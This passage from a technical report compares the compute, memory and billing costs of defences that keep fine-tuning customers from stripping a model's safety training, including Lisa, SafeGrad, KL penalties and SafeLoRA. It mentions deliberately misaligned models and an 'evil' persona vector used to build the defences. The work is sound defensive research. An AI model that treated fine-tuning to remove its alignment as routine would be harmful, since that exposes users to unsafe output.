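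The count leaves out the optimizer, the attention calculation and idle GPU time. Many training programs save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass. This adds one forward pass to the undefended count, so a KL penalty adds only 25–33%.

### Measured time and memory

Entesari and Fazlyab timed five methods on one A100 GPU while fine-tuning Qwen 3.5 4B on SST-2 with LoRA.

| Method | Median time per step | Time relative to undefended | GPU memory |
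|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 137 ms | 1.00 | 14.5 GB |
| Lisa | 139 ms | 1.00 | 14.8 GB |
| Chance-constrained | 282 ms | 2.01 | 16.7 GB |
| SafeGrad | 335 ms | 2.38 | 26.1 GB |
| AsFT | 526 ms | 3.73 | 16.1 GB |

The estimate works well for the two methods that use a separate safety batch. It predicts 2 for the chance-constrained method and 2.5 for SafeGrad, which also runs the starting model on the safety batch to compute its KL loss. The chance-constrained method needs only the starting model's loss on each safety example, which the provider can compute once and store.

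SafeGrad could probably avoid much of its extra pass too by storing the starting model's probabilities, which never change. In Yi and colleagues' runs of 1,000 steps, a safety batch of ten would use each of their 100 safety examples about 100 times. Storing the probabilities for those examples would take about 3 GB, given answers of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000. SafeGrad's high memory use may also be avoidable, because LoRA removes the need for a second copy of the model, which takes about 8 GB for a 4B model.

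The count is clearly too low for AsFT because it omits the work of computing the penalty. For each adapted matrix, the penalty multiplies a projection matrix by the LoRA update. If both are 4,096 by 4,096, that product takes as much work as passing 4,096 tokens through the layer, far more than a small batch of movie-review sentences contains. At rank 32, multiplying the projection by the thin matrix $B$ first would take only as much work as passing 32 tokens through the layer. AsFT's slowness may therefore come from its implementation, and the penalty's share of the training time should shrink with larger batches.

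The batch size in these measurements is uncertain. Entesari and Fazlyab report a batch size of ten, but 28 examples per second at 137 ms per step works out to about four examples per step. They also seem to have calculated the relative times from examples per second. The median step times give slightly higher ratios, 2.45 for SafeGrad and 3.84 for AsFT.

Huang and colleagues measured 125.1 seconds per 1,000 steps for Lisa and 115.5 for undefended training, an increase of 8.3%. The increase is about 20% with the extra steps needed to make up for the safety blocks. They argue that the overhead isn't a serious concern because it depends on the number of trainable parameters and not on the amount of data. That is true of a single step, but a larger dataset takes more steps, so the total overhead still grows with the amount of data.

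Lisa also used 3.1 GB more memory than undefended training. The Lisa paper attributes this to the stored checkpoint that anchors the pull, but its figures don't fit that explanation, because alternation without a pull needs no such checkpoint and still used 2.9 GB more. Longer safety examples might account for most of the increase.

Yi and colleagues report memory multiplied by time, which is closer to what a provider pays if several jobs share a GPU. Undefended training took 7.3 gigabyte-hours, SafeGrad 27.7 and Lisa 18.3. SafeGrad used 3.8 times as much as undefended training, roughly in line with the 4.3 times that Entesari and Fazlyab's time and memory measurements imply. Lisa used 2.5 times as much, whereas the other two sets of measurements imply an increase of at most 15% for the same number of steps. Yi and colleagues don't explain the larger increase for Lisa, which may reflect their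 implementation more than the method.

Another version of SafeGrad replaced the KL loss with ordinary training on written refusals. It used 14.4 gigabyte-hours, about twice as much as undefended fine-tuning, but its harmful score was 11.7%, compared with 4.4% with the KL loss.

### Is a KL penalty nearly free?

Kaczér and colleagues call the KL penalty's training overhead negligible but report no timings. That description may be fair for memory, but the extra forward pass takes time.

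Their own assumptions imply a smaller increase than the estimated 33–50%. In a separate calculation, they assume that a training step takes nine times as much computing as a forward pass, partly because training uses the GPU less efficiently. One more forward pass would then add 11%. The real figure probably depends on the hardware and batch size, and a provider could measure it in a few minutes.

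### A single backward pass

The chance-constrained method is slow because it needs the task gradient and the safety gradient separately to work out how much to correct each step. Entesari and Fazlyab also tried a primal-dual version, which avoids this. In the usual form of such a scheme, the program keeps a running weight $\lambda$ on the safety constraint $g$ and updates it after each step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda\, g),$$

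where $\eta_\lambda$ controls how fast the weight changes. The weight rises while the model violates the constraint and falls once the model satisfies it. Training can then minimize $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda g$ with one backward pass. The disadvantage is that the correction comes late, since $\lambda$ grows only after a violation.

| Task | Harmful score, original | Harmful score, primal-dual | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, primal-dual |
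|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 31.7% | 31.1% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| AG News | 32.4% | 34.6% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| GSM8K | 30.3% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 15.5% |

Safety fell substantially only on GSM8K, where the harmful score rose by 7.7 points. Neither version learned any math in that test, so the result doesn't show how they would compare on a task they do learn.

The saving is also uncertain. Entesari and Fazlyab expect the running time to fall to that of an ordinary penalty but don't report a measurement. The safety batch still needs its own forward and backward computation, so the estimate stays at four forward passes per step. Any gain would have to come from the GPU processing one combined pass more efficiently than two small ones. That is plausible for small batches but less likely for large ones that already keep the GPU busy.

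### Preparation that customers can share

Most defenses require the provider to prepare the starting model or the safety data before any customer submits a fine-tuning job. The provider can do this once for each starting model and spread the effort over every job that uses it.

Preparing a persona vector, for example, took Kaczér and colleagues less than one GPU-hour. The model answers a set of questions under an "evil" system prompt and again under a helpful one, and another model checks that the answers fit the prompts. The vector is the average difference in activations between the two sets of answers. Adding it during training takes almost no extra compute.

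Scoring safety data takes longer. Interleaving+ and Interleaving++ run every candidate example through the aligned model and through $K$ deliberately misaligned ones. As a share of the work spent on fine-tuning, this comes to

$$\frac{(K+1)\,n_{\text{candidates}}}{R\; n_{\text{task}}\; n_{\text{runs}}},$$

where $R$ is the work of training on an example divided by that of a forward pass. (The published formula has the two dataset sizes swapped, but the worked example fits this version.) With three misaligned models, 10,000 candidates, 6,000 task examples per customer and $R = 9$, the share is 74% for one customer and 0.74% for 100. Kaczér and colleagues put the scoring at about 0.7 GPU-hours and the 100 fine-tuning runs at about 80. If $R$ is only 2, as in the count for LoRA, the share for 100 customers rises to 3.3%.

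The calculation omits the training of the three misaligned models. If each takes as long as one customer's run, training them takes 2.4 GPU-hours, over three times as much as the scoring. That is still only 0.024 GPU-hours per customer when 100 customers share the models. The provider also has to keep these models away from the public, which may be the greater burden.

The amount of safety data varies widely between methods. SafeGrad worked as well with 20 examples as with 200 in Yi and colleagues' tests, while the chance-constrained method used 5,000 and Lisa used 10,000. These examples came from public collections, so the researchers didn't have to write them. They still need checking, though, because the BeaverTails answers did a lot of harm in data mixing.

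SafeLoRA, PACT and the main version of AsFT need the model's unaligned base version. A company that trained the model will have it, but a company that hosts another developer's model can get it only if that developer publishes it. With SaLoRA, the provider can reuse the same safety directions across customers but has to recompute the starting values for each job because they depend on the customer's data.

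Shared preparation can be reused only while the starting model stays in service. According to Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, Tinker, a service for fine-tuning mostly open-weight models, retired 19 models on one day in June 2026, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which many of the defense experiments use. A provider would have to recompute vectors, scores and projections for each replacement.

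### Finding settings for each customer

Searching for good settings may take more compute than the defense itself. Kaczér and colleagues found that their methods were highly sensitive to these settings, and no single KL penalty strength suited all four of their harmful datasets. If a provider tried all five of their strengths for each customer, with each run taking 1.5 times the compute of an undefended run, the search would take as much compute as 7.5 undefended runs per customer.

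Entesari and Fazlyab tuned the chance-constrained method once, trying nine combinations of settings on SST-2, and used the result for every model and task. The search took roughly as much compute as 18 undefended runs, but many customers could share a single search. However, the settings may not carry over. They suspect that a starting model with a lower loss on the safety data needs a tighter limit, but they didn't retune the method for such models.

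Because SafeLoRA acts after training, a provider can train once, apply several thresholds to the finished update and test each version. Drift penalties and SafeGrad need a new training run for each setting.

Every candidate also needs a safety test. Entesari and Fazlyab generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 700 harmful prompts, or at most 358,400 tokens. At Thinking Machines' price for Qwen3.5 9B, $0.807 per million generated tokens, this would cost at most $0.29, plus a little for reading the prompts and running the judge.

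GradShield retrains only when an upload fails its first safety test. Scoring every example takes about as much compute as another pass through the data, so a three-pass job with one retry takes the equivalent of about seven passes.

### The bill for a sample job

Suppose a customer trains for three passes over 10,000 examples of 300 tokens each, or 9 million tokens in all. Tinker charges $1.463 per million training tokens for Qwen3.5 9B and $32 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model. Training without a defense would cost $13.17 for Qwen and $288 for Kimi. The table shows how much each defense would add with LoRA if the price rose in proportion to the estimated compute.

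| Defense | Added work | Added bill, Qwen3.5 9B | Added bill, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixing, 5% extra | 5% | $0.66 | $14.40 |
| Lisa, to make up the missing steps | 11% | $1.46 | $32.00 |
| KL penalty on the customer's data | 50% | $6.58 | $144.00 |
| Chance-constrained | 100% | $13.17 | $288.00 |
| SafeGrad | 150% | $19.75 | $432.00 |
| SafeLoRA | almost none | about $0 | about $0 |

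For the smaller model, these amounts would matter little to a company. Searching over five KL strengths would bring the total to about $99 for Qwen3.5 9B and $2,160 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, excluding safety tests. Without a defense, the same sample job would cost $225 on GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI charges its remaining fine-tuning customers $25 per million training tokens.

The bill may not be proportional to the compute used. Thinking Machines charges the full training price for a forward pass during training, even without a backward pass. Under that rule, a KL penalty would add $13.17 to the Qwen job instead of $6.58, and SafeGrad would add $26.33.

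Together AI's *Pricing* describes a different scheme, in which the company multiplies the number of tokens in the training data by the number of epochs and adds any validation tokens. Mixed-in safety data would raise the bill if the provider counted it as part of the customer's data. An extra pass through the model for a KL penalty wouldn't change the token count, so the provider would have to pay for it itself or raise its rate. If a customer turns off packing, which combines short examples into longer sequences, Together AI charges for every example at the maximum length, so a one-line refusal costs as much as a long document.

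A defense might not raise the price of a small job. Together AI charges a minimum of $4 for most models, so a job with $2 worth of tokens costs $4 even if a defense doubles the number of tokens.
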